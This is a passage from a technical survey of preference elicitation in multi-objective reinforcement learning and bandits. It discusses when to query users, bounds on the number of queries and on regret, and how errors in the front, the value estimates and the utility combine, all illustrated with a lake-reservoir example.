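*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that utility can vary widely between users even when the system behaves the same way. The Pareto front depends only on the environment and the objectives, so every user can choose from the same front.

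With enough users, learning one front takes fewer training steps than training separately for each user. Li and Guo's robot tasks take 8 million steps per user. If a good front took 40 million, the two approaches would take the same number of steps for five users. For 100 users, separate training would take 800 million steps, while the front would still take 40 million. Each user still has to answer questions, although earlier users' answers can help. Huber and colleagues note that if past data give a good prior, the system can offer a new user a menu without asking anything.

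A front also helps a single user whose preferences change. Suppose that after a flood, the lake operator lowers the weight on irrigation from 0.5 to 0.3. With a finished front, the operator can switch from B to C that day. A system that stopped training policies near C because of the operator's earlier answers would have to resume training them. Reymond and colleagues count adaptation to changing preferences as an advantage of asking during learning, which holds as long as learning continues. But if a new dam upstream alters the lake's inflow, all the value vectors in a stored front may be wrong, and the system has to learn the front again whoever the user is.

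### Which timing suits which problem

Asking the user before learning makes most sense when trials are expensive and the user already knows the trade-offs well. An operator who has run the same lake for twenty years can judge hypothetical seasons far better than a newcomer. Asking first also works better when the user's utility is close to linear, since answers about imagined results then carry over to real ones. The system should still keep some alternatives in case its estimate of that utility is off.

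Asking after learning suits problems with two or three objectives and a simulator that takes little compute, where learning a good Pareto front is feasible. It becomes more attractive with each additional user. With many objectives or few trials, the front is likely to be too sparse or inaccurate, and the evidence favours asking during learning if the user can be reached. Even then, the first questions may have to wait until after some initial training, as in Li and Guo's system.

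If a user can answer only once, the best time to ask may be shortly before learning ends. Ungredda and Branke describe an earlier method in which the user picks one point from an approximate Pareto front while some of the budget is left. The system then uses the rest to look for something better near that point.

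## How many questions are needed?

The number of questions used in tests so far doesn't show how many each choice required. Query complexity is the number of queries a system needs to reach a policy of a stated quality. Most proofs about it assume linear utility and truthful answers.

### Halving the front

With two objectives, the system can order the lake policies from most irrigation to least, as A, B, C, D. For a user with linear utility, utility rises to a single peak along this order and then falls. The system can therefore ask the user to compare two neighbours in the middle, then discard the less preferred policy and everything beyond it. This is why two questions, one about B and C and one about A and B, settled the choice in the first section. Each question halves the list, so 1,000 policies take 10 questions and a million take 20.

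This works only if every policy on the list is best for some weight. Suppose the list also included policy E, with value vector (6, 7), between B and C. A user with w = 0.45 gets 6.9 from B, 6.55 from E and 6.65 from C, so utility dips at E. If the system compared E with C, this user would choose C, and the system would wrongly discard B.

No method that relies on yes-or-no answers can beat halving in the worst case. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, use the standard argument that each answer provides at most one bit. A system that must pick out one of n possible best policies therefore needs at least log₂ n answers in the worst case. Ten answers, for example, can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies.

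A system can ask fewer questions if it looks for one of the user's top options instead of the exact favourite. In *Interactive Search for One of the Top-k*, Wang, Wong and Xie (2021) prove that finding any one of the user's m favourites among n options can require on the order of log₂(n/m) questions, and they give a method for two attributes that matches this bound. With 1,000 options, log₂(n/m) is about 4.3 for m = 50, compared with about 10 for m = 1. They cite marketing research that recommends asking at most around ten questions. In their experiments, methods that searched for the exact favourite often needed more than 15. However, a high rank doesn't guarantee a small loss. With the second-best lake policy, the user with w = 0.5 loses half a unit of utility, but a user who cares only about irrigation loses 2 units.

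Richer answers also reduce the number of rounds. Picking a favourite from four options provides at most 2 bits of information, while sorting all four provides up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. *Sorting-based Interactive Regret Minimization* (2020) uses sorting to improve on a method that needed nine rounds with four options each. Wang and colleagues object that sorting amounts to picking a favourite several times, so the user does about as much work as before.

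### What extra objectives cost

With three objectives, two weights are unknown, and the policies no longer form a line that the system can cut in half. Zhang, Tatti and Gionis (2023), in *Finding Favourite Tuples on Data Streams with Provably Few Comparisons*, describe a simple hard case. Suppose there are 11 objectives and 11 policies, and each policy scores 10 on a different objective and 0 on the rest. Comparing two policies shows which of two weights is larger and nothing about the other nine. Every policy except the best has to lose at least once, so the system needs 10 questions, although the one-bit argument gives a minimum of only 4.

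Jamieson and Nowak show that even when two numbers describe each option, some arrangements of n options need at least n − 1 comparisons to put in order. They consider such cases atypical, so they study the average number of comparisons when every possible order is equally likely. Their algorithm takes the options in random order and asks about a pair only if earlier answers don't already imply the result. When the jth option arrives, there are j − 1 possible questions, but each has only about a 1/j² chance of not being settled by earlier answers, so the algorithm asks about 1/j questions for that option on average. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n grows like log n. With d dimensions, finding the complete order takes on the order of d log n comparisons on average.

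Choosing questions at random loses nearly all of this advantage. For example, 100 options in two dimensions form 4,950 pairs. By Jamieson and Nowak's formula, the answers for a random half of those pairs would determine the complete order with a probability of only about 25%.

Tolerating a small loss helps in the worst case too. Suppose a user with k objectives will accept any option whose utility is within a share ε of the best. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Nanongkai and others that finding one takes at least on the order of k log(1/ε) comparisons. Nanongkai's method needs on the order of k log(k/ε), which is close to the minimum, but it asks users to compare invented options. Zhang's method uses only real options and needs at most on the order of k log²(k/ε) log n comparisons. Its guarantee still holds if users can declare a tie between options of nearly equal utility.

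For 1,000 options, three objectives and ε = 0.05, these formulas give about 9, 12 and 350 questions if we ignore their constants and use natural logarithms. Comparing each option with the best so far would take 999 questions. For a front of 300 policies, the formula for real options gives about 290 questions, only slightly fewer than the 299 this simple method needs.

All these savings depend on knowing the value vectors, which let the system use an answer about one pair to predict others. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) studies the case without them, where the user says how many times better one option is than another. With 15 options there are 105 pairs, but the system first asks only 15 questions, enough to link every option to every other directly or indirectly. It then repeatedly asks the user to compare the current leader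 with the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. It stops when the estimated probability of losing more than 5% falls to 10% or less.

In simulations that allowed two extra questions per option, this rule saved 11 to 36% of them. At most 9.5% of the runs it stopped had a larger loss than the user was meant to accept. Even with a 36% saving, 15 options would still require about 34 questions.

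### Measuring preferences against "do nothing"

The lake operator has about 10⁵⁷ possible policies, too many for the system to list. Shao and colleagues instead learn the user's weights on the objectives from a handful of policies. Comparing two policies normally reveals only which is better. To find out how much better, they mix one of them with a policy that does nothing and is worth 0 on every objective. For a user with linear utility, playing policy A with probability 0.5 and doing nothing otherwise is worth exactly half as much as always playing A.

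The algorithm has five steps:

1. Find the best policy for each objective alone. Ask the user to compare these specialists, and call the favourite the benchmark.
2. Add other policies until their value vectors span every direction that any policy can reach. Each new one has a large component in a direction the earlier ones don't cover. Together they are the basis policies. This step needs no questions.
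3. For every other basis policy, find its utility as a fraction or multiple of the benchmark's. Vary the probability in a mixture with "do nothing" until the user can't tell the two options apart.
4. Turn these ratios into equations and solve them for the weights.
5. Compute the best policy for those weights.

At the lake, the specialists are A, with value vector (10, 2), and D, with (1, 9). Suppose the user has w = 0.5 and can tell two policies apart only if their utilities differ by more than ε = 0.3.

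| Query | Utilities | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A or D | 6 and 5 | A |
| D, or A played 50% of the time | 5 and 3 | D |
| D, or A played 75% of the time | 5 and 4.5 | D |
| D, or A played 87.5% of the time | 5 and 5.25 | Indistinguishable |

The system concludes that D is worth about 0.875 times as much as A. The true ratio is 5/6, or about 0.833. The equation for the weight is

0.875(2 + 8w) = 9 − 8w,

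which gives w = 7.25/15, or about 0.48. B is best for every weight between 0.4 and 2/3, so the system chooses B after four queries, although the user has never seen B. This user would have accepted any ratio between 0.783 and 0.883, and every ratio in that range puts w between 0.48 and 0.52.

Starting at 50% is a shortcut that works here because the user has already said that A is better than D. The published algorithm starts at a ratio of 2k, which is 4 for the lake. It would try 4, 2 and 1 before reaching 0.5 and would need seven queries in all, compared with two when the system halved a known front. But the algorithm doesn't have to compute that front. It solves at most on the order of k² ordinary single-objective problems instead.

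The savings are even greater with many users, because only the choice of benchmark in the first step depends on the user, and there are at most k possible benchmarks. For 100 lake users, the system would compute at most two sets of basis policies and then ask each user about the ratios.

### What the guarantee promises

For k objectives, choosing the benchmark takes k − 1 queries. Up to k − 1 ratios must then be found, each by repeatedly halving an interval until the user sees no difference. The total is O(k log(k/ε)) queries. A user who can notice differences a tenth as large needs only about three more queries per ratio. The number of objectives matters more. If each ratio took three queries, as in the lake example, the 11 objectives of the Amsterdam traffic problem would take 10 + 30 = 40 queries.

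The benchmark has to be reasonably good, because a small error in utility would be a large share of a poor benchmark's value. At least one specialist is always good enough. The best policy's utility is a sum of k parts, one for each objective, and no part can exceed what that objective's specialist achieves, so some specialist must provide at least 1/k of the best achievable utility. The user's limited precision can make the system choose a slightly worse specialist as the benchmark, but it still provides at least 1/(2k) of the best utility if ε is no larger than that amount.

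Some ratios are still risky to use. Suppose three basis policies have value vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, η), where η is tiny. The first and third are almost identical, so the user can't tell them apart and the estimated weight on the third objective may be far off. But no policy can achieve much on that objective, so the error has little effect on the final choice.

Shao and colleagues use this fact in a second version of the algorithm, which ignores directions in which no policy gets further than a cutoff c. Ignoring them adds a loss proportional to c, while the weakest directions that remain can magnify the user's imprecision to about ε/c². The two losses balance when c is proportional to ε^(1/3), which explains the cube root in the guarantee.

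| Version | Bound on the selection loss, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Keeps all basis policies | (√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) · ε^(1/3) |
| Ignores weak directions | k^(13/6) · ε^(1/3) |

Here d is the number of independent directions among the value vectors, which is at most k. When the number of objectives rises from 2 to 11 and d = k, the first bound grows by a factor of about 25 million and the second by a factor of about 40. But the second version requires the system to set the cutoff in advance, so the system needs to know ε. It can estimate ε by having the user compare the benchmark with slightly diluted copies of itself. To the lake user, A starts to look the same as its copy when the copy's chance of doing nothing falls to 5%.

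Because of the cube root, halving the bound requires a user who is eight times as precise. Asking more questions doesn't help, since each search ends once two options seem equal. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could improve on the cube root.

The guarantee's main assumptions are that utility is linear, that the system knows how the environment responds to every action, and that the user answers correctly whenever the difference exceeds ε. If the system has to learn the environment first, errors in its model add to the loss.

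The "do nothing" policy is also strange to ask about. Shao and colleagues give the examples of not commuting and refusing to play a game of chess, but a dammed lake keeps filling when its operator does nothing, so a real lake may have no policy with value (0, 0). A user who dislikes gambles may also reject an 87.5% chance of A for reasons unrelated to irrigation or floods. Showing weighted trajectory sets instead of policies makes the options easier to read but doesn't remove either difficulty.

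### Regret when the rewards are unknown

In a bandit, the system also has to learn what each arm yields, and the usual measure of performance is regret over T pulls. *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* first proves that if a system ignores its users' preferences, some users' regret grows in proportion to T whenever at least two arms are on the Pareto front.

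To see why, suppose the system in the lake example follows the same plan for everyone. If it runs B in at least half of all years, a user with w = 0.9 loses at least 1.4 in each of those years, because A is worth 9.2 to this user and B only 7.8. If it runs B less often, a user with w = 0.5 loses at least 0.5 in more than half of the years. Either way, one of the two users loses at least 0.25 a year on average, however well the system knows the arms.

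Learning the user's weights removes this problem, and how quickly depends on the feedback. In the easiest case, the user reveals that round's weights after every pull. The algorithm PRUCB-UP averages the revealed weights and chooses arms by their upper confidence bounds. It needs no bonus for exploring preferences, because the user reveals the weights whichever arm the system pulls. With n arms, its regret is at most on the order of

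nS(log T + k²),

where S is the largest possible sum of the weights. The constant also depends on how much worse the other arms are than the best one. The k² term comes from not knowing the preferences at first, and it doesn't grow with time. Learning preferences is therefore cheap in this setting, but only because the user does what most people find very hard and states the weights.

The second algorithm, PRUCB-HP, receives only the reward vector and an overall rating, as when a hotel guest rates the location, the room and the whole stay, and estimates the user's weights by regression. Because the weights vary a little from round to round, the ratings of high-reward arms are noisier than those of low-reward arms. In a small simulation, 80 pulls of an arm averaging (0.2, 0.2) gave a more accurate estimate of the weights than 80 pulls of one averaging (0.8, 0.8), so the most informative arms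 may be ones the user would rather avoid.

PRUCB-HP gives ratings of high-reward pulls less influence in the regression and adds a bonus for arms that would sharpen its estimate of the weights. Its regret over T pulls grows roughly like k√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. When T rises from 100 to 10,000, √T rises only tenfold, so the average regret per pull falls to about a tenth.

### Why rankings of objectives are not enough

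MO-PQUCB learns partly from users' requests, which can't determine the weights on their own. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* proves that a system with no other information about preferences has linear regret. The paper treats each request as a ranking of the objectives the user mentions and uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. The user names objective i first with probability

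exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ),

then chooses the next from those left in the same way. A number added to every weight cancels out of this fraction.

The paper's proof uses two arms, one that always returns (0, 1) and another that always returns (0.7, 0.7). A user with weights (0.1, 0.3) gets 0.3 from the first arm and 0.28 from the second, while a user with weights (0.4, 0.6) gets 0.6 and 0.7. The second user's weights are each 0.3 higher than the first user's, so a system that receives only requests must treat the two users alike. If it pulls the second arm at least half the time, the first user loses at least 0.01 per pull on average. Otherwise, the second user loses at least 0.05 per pull on average. One user's regret is therefore linear in T.

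The problem arises because adding a number *a* to every weight raises each arm's utility by *a* times its total reward. The lake policies have totals of 12, 14, 13 and 10, so a positive shift favours B. If all arms had the same total, the shift would not affect the choice. The problem would also disappear if the system knew that the weights summed to 1, because only one shift would satisfy that constraint.

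The impossibility doesn't apply to comparisons of policies. A single question comparing A and B distinguishes the two lake users from the earlier example, with weights (3, 1) and (5, 3), which requests can't do.

MO-PQUCB supplies the missing information with a rating after each pull. Suppose the requests have shown that the weight on irrigation is 2 more than the weight on flood safety, f. If the user then rates B at 30,

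8(f + 2) + 6f = 30,

so f = 1 and the weights are (3, 1). A rating of 58 would give f = 3 and weights of (5, 3). With noisy data, the algorithm minimises the squared errors in the ratings plus a penalty for departing from the weights suggested by the requests. The penalty applies mainly to the differences between weights, which leaves the ratings to set their overall level.

For each user, MO-PQUCB's regret is on the order of √(T log T), compared with a bound of √T log T for learning from ratings without requests. The improvement is a factor of √(log T), or about 3 for 10,000 pulls if the constants are equal. The gain is modest because ratings alone already give sub-linear regret.

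Requests that name more objectives help more. In theory, a request that names several objectives in order is worth about as much as that many separate requests naming one each. In simulations with 20 objectives, regret was much lower when users named their top five or ten than when they named only one. MO-PQUCB had the lowest regret of eight algorithms on data from hotel and beer reviews, but the users were simulated, with linear weights fitted to the reviews.

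### The guarantees side by side

The table leaves out constant factors, and every row assumes linear utility.

| Method | What the user provides | Other assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamieson and Nowak | Comparisons of listed options | Known values, truthful answers, all orders equally likely | Full order after k log n queries on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | Comparisons of listed options | Known values, truthful answers | Loss of at most a share ε after k log²(k/ε) log n queries |
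| Shao and colleagues | Comparisons with "do nothing" mixtures | Known environment, answers reliable beyond ε | Loss of k^(13/6) ε^(1/3) after k log(k/ε) queries |
| Any method that ignores preferences | Nothing | At least two arms on the front | Regret proportional to T for some users |
| PRUCB-UP | Weights after each pull | Unknown rewards | Regret of log T |
| PRUCB-HP | A rating after each pull | Unknown rewards | Regret of about √T |
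| Any method that uses only rankings | Rankings of objectives | Plackett–Luce model, weights with no fixed sum | Regret proportional to T for some users |
| MO-PQUCB | Rankings and ratings | Plackett–Luce model, unknown rewards | Regret of √(T log T) |

The first three methods need few questions but must be given the values of the options or a model of the environment. The bandit algorithms learn the rewards but need feedback in almost every round, so they can have low regret and still require a lot of work from the user. None of these guarantees covers the setting of ITS and GUTS, in which the rewards are unknown and the user compares value vectors only occasionally.

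### When utility is not linear

Some nonlinear utilities are no harder to learn than linear ones. Jamieson and Nowak's analysis covers users who want to be as close as possible to an ideal point r. Subtracting one squared distance from another gives

‖v − r‖² − ‖v′ − r‖² = ‖v‖² − ‖v′‖² − 2r·(v − v′),

and r appears only in a linear term. If a lake user prefers B to C, then 6r₁ − 4r₂ must be greater than 11. Each answer therefore cuts the space of ideal points along a straight line, just as it would cut a space of weights, and the average of about d log n comparisons still holds.

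The same method works for an ordered weighted average, which weights the worst and best results instead of named objectives. Suppose a lake user gives weight a to whichever objective scores lower and 1 − a to the other. B is then worth 8 − 2a and A is worth 10 − 8a, so if the user chooses B, a is above 1/3. In *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020) learn such weights from noisy comparisons when there are too many options to list. Numerical tests support their approach.

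With two objectives, halving the front works as long as the user's utility has a single peak along it, even if the utility isn't linear. For example, the user who insists on at least 7 for flood safety and then wants as much irrigation as possible has such a utility if they also prefer smaller shortfalls when a policy misses the target. Along the line A, B, E, C, D, their utility rises until E and then falls. The system finds E in two questions, by asking the user to compare E with C and then B with E.

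If the system assumes only that more of every objective is better, any order of the policies on a Pareto front is possible, because none of them dominates another. Finding the best policy on a front of n policies then always takes n − 1 pairwise questions, because every other policy has to lose a comparison. For the 75 traffic settings in Amsterdam, that would be 74 questions. The experts stopped after 20 and 22, so the system could have found their true favourites reliably only if their preferences had a regular shape that its Gaussian process could learn.

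## How do errors in the front and in the utility combine?

Most of the query bounds in the last section assume exact values for every policy the system could offer. When the system has to learn its policies, training may miss the user's best policy, leaving the closest one on the approximate front some distance away. The estimated values of the learned policies may also be wrong, and so may the estimate of the user's utility function. An error that does no harm on its own can do so when combined with another.

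### Adding up the errors

Let v* be the value vector of the user's best achievable policy, u the user's true utility function and û the system's estimate of it. Each trained policy has a true value vector V and an estimated one, V̂. Three numbers measure the errors:

- δ is the distance from v* to the true value vector of the nearest trained policy, p.
- η is the largest distance between V and V̂ for any trained policy.
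- ε is the largest difference between u and û at any achievable value vector.

Distance here means the largest difference on any one objective. L is the steepest slope of u, so moving a value vector by a distance of 1 changes its utility by at most L. L′ is the steepest slope of û. If u and û are linear with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, L and L′ are both 1.

The system chooses the policy q with the highest estimated utility, û(V̂(q)). The selection loss, u(v*) − u(V(q)), splits into six differences.

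| Difference | At most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| u(v*) − u(V(p)) | Lδ | Training missed the best policy |
| u(V(p)) − û(V(p)) | ε | The utility function is wrong at p |
| û(V(p)) − û(V̂(p)) | L′η | The value estimate for p is wrong |
| û(V̂(p)) − û(V̂(q)) | 0 | The system ranked q at least as high as p |
| û(V̂(q)) − û(V(q)) | L′η | The value estimate for q is wrong |
| û(V(q)) − u(V(q)) | ε | The utility function is wrong at q |

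When we add the rows, everything cancels except the first and last terms, so

selection loss ≤ Lδ + 2ε + 2L′η.

This derivation is elementary and not a theorem from the literature, but parts of it resemble published results. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, proposed judging an approximate front by the largest utility loss it can cause or by its average utility. Hayes and colleagues note that the largest loss is bounded if the front is accurate to within a known distance and the slope of the utility function is bounded. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) gives that bound as √n·Lδ for n objectives. The √n appears when L is the slope per unit of straight-line distance. The most similar result is one that Regan and Boutilier use for minimax regret. If the best policy on the system's incomplete list is always within some amount of the best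 achievable value, using the list adds at most twice that amount to the recommendation's largest possible loss.

Adding a constant to û or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the system's choice, so ε should be measured after shifting and scaling û to fit u as closely as possible. The bound doesn't apply to a utility function that jumps, because no finite L exists. For example, if a lake user rejects anything below 7 for flood safety, a policy that scores 6.99 may be worth nothing to them.

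### The lake with an imperfect policy

Suppose training stops slightly too early and produces B′, with value vector (7.6, 5.6), instead of B. The user's weight on irrigation is 0.5, but the system estimates it as 0.45. The value estimates are exact.

| Trained policies | Estimated w | System's choice | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.5 | B | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.45 | B | 0 |
| A, B′, C, D | 0.5 | B′ | 0.4 |
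| A, B′, C, D | 0.45 | C | 0.5 |

The weight error does no harm when B is available, because B is the best policy for every weight between 0.4 and 2/3. B′ beats C only when w is above 0.48. At w = 0.45, B′ scores 6.5 and C scores 6.65, so the system picks C. Poor training therefore made the best available policy worse and left less room for error in the weight.

The general bound is loose here. B′ is 0.4 away from B, so Lδ = 0.4. The wrong weight changes a policy's utility by 0.05 times the difference between its two values, which comes to 0.4 for A and D, so ε = 0.4 and the bound is 1.2. For linear utilities, combining the two rows that contain ε gives a tighter bound. Their sum is the error in the weights multiplied by the difference between the value vectors of p and q. Here p is B′ and q is C, which differ by (2.6, −2.4), and the weights are wrong by (0.05, −0.05). The product is 0.25,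 so the bound falls to 0.65. The true loss is 0.15 lower still because C looked better than B′ by 0.15, and the derivation counts that row as zero.

For most users, B′ does less harm. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the system knows the weight, the loss from replacing B with B′ averages 0.08 and never exceeds 0.4. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* suggests judging fronts by a similar average, one that treats every point on the true front as equally likely to be a user's favourite.

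### Why distance between weights is a poor measure

An estimate of the weights should be judged by its error along the differences between achievable policies, rather than by its distance from the true weights. For example, weights of (5, 5) lead to exactly the same choices as (0.5, 0.5), although they are far apart.

A lemma in *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* shows that the order of two policies can flip only if the weights move by at least the utility gap divided by the distance between the policies' value vectors. This threshold is 0.5 divided by 3.61, or 0.139, for B and C, and 0.1 divided by 3.54, or 0.028, for B′ and C. Estimating w as 0.45 moves the pair of weights by 0.071, which is too little to flip the first order but more than enough to flip the second.

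The three policies of Shao and colleagues from the last section, with value vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, η), show how much the two measures can differ. Let η be 0.01, and suppose a user has weights of (1, 1, 1) and can't notice differences in utility of 0.05 or less. The first and third policies are worth 1 and 1.01 to this user, who would accept a ratio of 1.06 between them. The system would then set the third weight to 6 instead of 1. The standard proof multiplies this error of 5 by the length of the longest value vector, 1.41, which gives a bound of about 7 on the error in utility. This bound guarantees nothing, because the best policy is worth only 2.

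No policy achieves more than 0.01 on the third objective, so the wrong weight changes any policy's utility by at most 0.05. The system still chooses (1, 1, 0) by a wide margin. Shao and colleagues therefore measure the largest error in utility over all achievable policies, which is ε in the decomposition.

By the same reasoning, the jumps described in the first section are less harmful than they seem. If w is 0.66 and the system estimates 0.67, it picks A instead of B, but the user loses only 0.04 in utility, because A and B are almost equally good at that weight.

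### How accurate must the value estimates be?

Even when the whole front has been found, errors in the estimates of individual options can lead to the wrong choice. Durand and Gagné (2017) point out in *Estimating Quality in Multi-Objective Bandits Optimization* that a common measure of a front, the volume it encloses, doesn't capture these errors. They define a preference radius for each option. If every estimate is within its option's radius of the true value on every objective, the user's best option still ranks first.

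With linear weights that sum to 1, the worst case is that the system underestimates the best option by its full radius ρ* on every objective and overestimates a rival by ρ. The choice is safe as long as

u(best) − u(rival) > ρ* + ρ.

For the lake user with w = 0.5, B beats C by 0.5, A by 1 and D by 2. If the estimate for B is within 0.2, the estimate for C has to be within 0.3 to keep B ranked first, but the estimate for D can be off by almost 1.8, so measuring D precisely would waste trials. If training has produced B′ instead of B, the lead over C shrinks to 0.1, and both estimates have to be within 0.05. When yearly rewards have a standard deviation of 5, reducing the standard error to 0.25 takes 400 years of simulated runs, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 10,000.

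Durand and Gagné also use the radius to bound the regret of Thompson sampling when the utility function is known. The bound has the same inverse-square dependence on the radius, so a radius five times smaller means roughly 25 times as many pulls. Its constant is impractically large, though, because for two objectives it includes e²⁴, or about 26 billion.

Unlike the slope bound, the radius also works for users with strict limits. For the user who insists on at least 7 for flood safety, the best policy is E, with value vector (6, 7). E is exactly at the limit, so its radius is zero, and any underestimate of its flood safety rules it out. If the limit were 6.5, estimates within 0.5 for all five policies would be enough to select E, because E would still pass, B would still fail, and C would still have less irrigation than E.

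### When the rewards are learned too

If people's comparisons also supply the rewards, the system can train perfectly and still get the front wrong. Drago and colleagues show that even unlimited data from their four-answer model leaves the separate objectives partly undetermined. With two objectives, the data don't determine which is which, and with three or more, the learned objectives may be mixtures of the true ones. The data also can't separate how much the objectives conflict from how sensitive the user is to conflict, so the system has to fix that sensitivity in advance.

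Suppose it assumes that the lake user is twice as sensitive as they really are. The learned rewards then contain only half of the true conflict. If the labels are the right way round, training with weight w on the learned irrigation reward is equivalent to training with a true weight of 0.5 + 0.5(w − 0.5). As w goes from 0 to 1, the true weight only goes from 0.25 to 0.75. Training finds A, B and C but never D, and a user who cares only about flood safety loses 1 unit of utility.

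With two objectives, therefore, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned rewards is also best for some weighting of the true ones, but the learned front may omit part of the true front. The policy with the highest equally weighted sum of objectives always remains on the learned front, for any number of objectives.

With three objectives, weights on the learned objectives that are far from equal can correspond to negative weights on the true ones. In a case that Drago and colleagues construct, putting all the weight on one learned objective is equivalent to weighting the true objectives by 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. The system would then reject a change that improved the true objectives by 2.4, 2.4 and 10, because the weighted sum is slightly negative. They prove that a missed change can't improve all three objectives by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective,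 and that no smaller limit holds. With four or more objectives, their guarantee covers only weights close to equal.

Limited data add a further error, separate from the one caused by "incomparable" answers. Chaining the bounds gives a term that shrinks as one over the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving that term takes about 16 times as many comparisons.

### How an early mistake can persist

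The decomposition treats δ, η and ε as fixed, but in interactive learning each affects the others. The estimated utility determines where the system trains, the trained policies determine what it can ask the user, and the user's answers determine the next estimate.

Suppose an early misreading leads the lake system to estimate w as 0.3 when it is really 0.5. The system concentrates on C and D and leaves B half trained, with value vector (6, 4.5). It asks the user to compare C with D, and the user correctly picks C. It then asks the user to compare C, worth 6.5, with the half-trained B, worth 5.25. The user again correctly picks C, as they would for any w below 0.78. Neither answer contradicts the estimate, so the system recommends C without finishing B's training, and the user loses 0.5. A question about a fully trained B would have exposed the mistake.

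Exploration makes this less likely. Li and Guo use a seeding phase and a bonus for rarely seen policies for this purpose, and Quadt's group keeps an archive. A final check against very different policies also helps, but existing policies may not be enough. In the lake example, the user also prefers C to A, which shows only that w is below 0.545.

The check works better if it can trigger more training, and Regan and Boutilier give a rule for where to train. With linear utility, an incomplete set always falls furthest short at a corner. With two objectives, a corner is either an end of the range of weights or a weight where two policies in the set tie for best. If the lake system has A, C and D, then C and D tie at w = 0.2, and A and C tie at w = 0.545. At w = 0.2, no policy beats C and D. At w = 0.545, A and C are worth 6.36, but training finds B, which is worth 7.09. The user then compares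 B with C and chooses B, so one training run and one question remove the whole loss.

Regan and Boutilier tested the rule on a simulated system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. A caregiver's preferences had 12 unknown components. To keep each calculation under a second, the system began with fewer than 5% of the policies that could be best.

| | Fixed set of policies | Set updated between questions |
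|---|---|---|
| Questions to cut the bound on the loss to 20% of its initial value | Almost 35 | About 12 |
| Final result | Stalled at about 18% after roughly 40 questions | Found the best policy after about 60 questions |

The updated version replaced policies during the user's assumed ten seconds of thinking time. The experiment shows that questions alone can't make up for missing policies. It doesn't reproduce the full loop, because the answers contained no early mistakes and the system could calculate each new policy exactly, which a reinforcement learner can't do.

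### More training or more questions?

Regan and Boutilier's stopping rule offers a way to divide effort between asking questions and training policies. It adds the largest possible loss among the policies in the set to the largest shortfall of the set itself, and stops when the sum is acceptable. Suppose the lake system has A, B′, C and D and has narrowed w to between 0.45 and 0.55. It recommends B′, which falls at most 0.15 behind any other trained policy, but the set falls up to 0.4 short of what B would provide. More questions can therefore reduce the sum of 0.55 by at most 0.15, while more training can reduce it by 0.4, so training should come first unless it takes much more effort.

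A learner can't measure δ directly, because δ depends on policies it hasn't found. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, found that a small share of the potentially best policies can give very tight approximations to minimax regret, but that result alone doesn't guarantee that a particular set is good enough. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) describes a method, IPRO, that calculates an upper limit on δ during training. It keeps a list of points that bound the undiscovered part of the front and measures how far they are from the policies found so far. Suppose the lake system has found A, C and D, and A and D are known to be the best possible on their own objectives. Any missing policy between A and C then has to lie below (10, 8). That point is 5 away from C, so δ is at most 5 there. The actual distance from the missing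 policy, B, to C is 3.

The work needed to reduce each error also grows at a different rate. With two objectives, a truthful answer can halve the range of possible weights. Halving η takes four times as many evaluation runs. Halving the gaps between policies takes about twice as many policies with two objectives, but about 1,000 times as many with 11. With many objectives, it therefore takes less work to narrow the search with questions before training closely spaced policies, provided the system has explored enough to avoid locking in an early mistake.

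Sometimes training and elicitation each help little on their own. If the system has B′ and estimates w as 0.3, it chooses C and the user loses 0.5. Finishing B's training doesn't help, because the system would still choose C. Correcting the weight reduces the loss only to 0.4, but doing both removes the loss. A planner that looks one step ahead, like Ungredda and Branke's, can therefore undervalue training whose benefit depends on the user's next answer.

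## What if answers are noisy, inconsistent or changing?

Suppose a lake user picks C over B on Monday and B over C on Tuesday. The user may have clicked the wrong button on one day, or a drought warning on Monday night may have changed what they want. Contradictory or misleading answers have at least five causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

| Cause | What happens if the system asks again | What helps |
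|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The answer sometimes differs | An error rate in the model, repeated questions |
| Lasting bias | The same answer, unless the system changes how it asks | Several ways of asking, several starting points |
| Wrong model of utility | The same answer, but the model can't fit all the answers together | A more flexible model |
| Preference formed during questioning | Answers vary at first and then settle | Time to explore, freedom to revise |
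| Real change of preference | Answers agree before the change and agree after it, but not with each other | Less weight on old answers |

### Slips that average out

In the lake example, two answers determine the choice: B over C, and B over A. If each answer is independently wrong 20% of the time, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. If the system asks each question three times and uses the majority answer, that answer is right 89.6% of the time (0.512 for three right answers plus 0.384 for exactly two). Both majority answers are then right in about 80% of cases, but this takes six queries instead of two. Skipping the third question whenever the first two answers agree gives the same 80% with an average of 4.6 queries.

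A vote on each question doesn't use what the answers to other questions show about the same weight. A Bayesian system can instead use a response model in which every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, however close the two options are. If all weights from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start, the probability that B is the best policy rises from 0.27 before any questions to 0.59 after the two answers. A system that treated the answers as certain would set that probability to 1 and stop asking questions.

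If the model includes an error rate, the system can also check an answer without repeating the question. The answer "B over C" implies that w is above 0.4, and anyone with such a weight also prefers B to D. A system that treats every answer as correct has no reason to ask about B and D, but one that allows for mistakes may well ask, because a choice of D would conflict with the first answer.

### Mistakes that repeat

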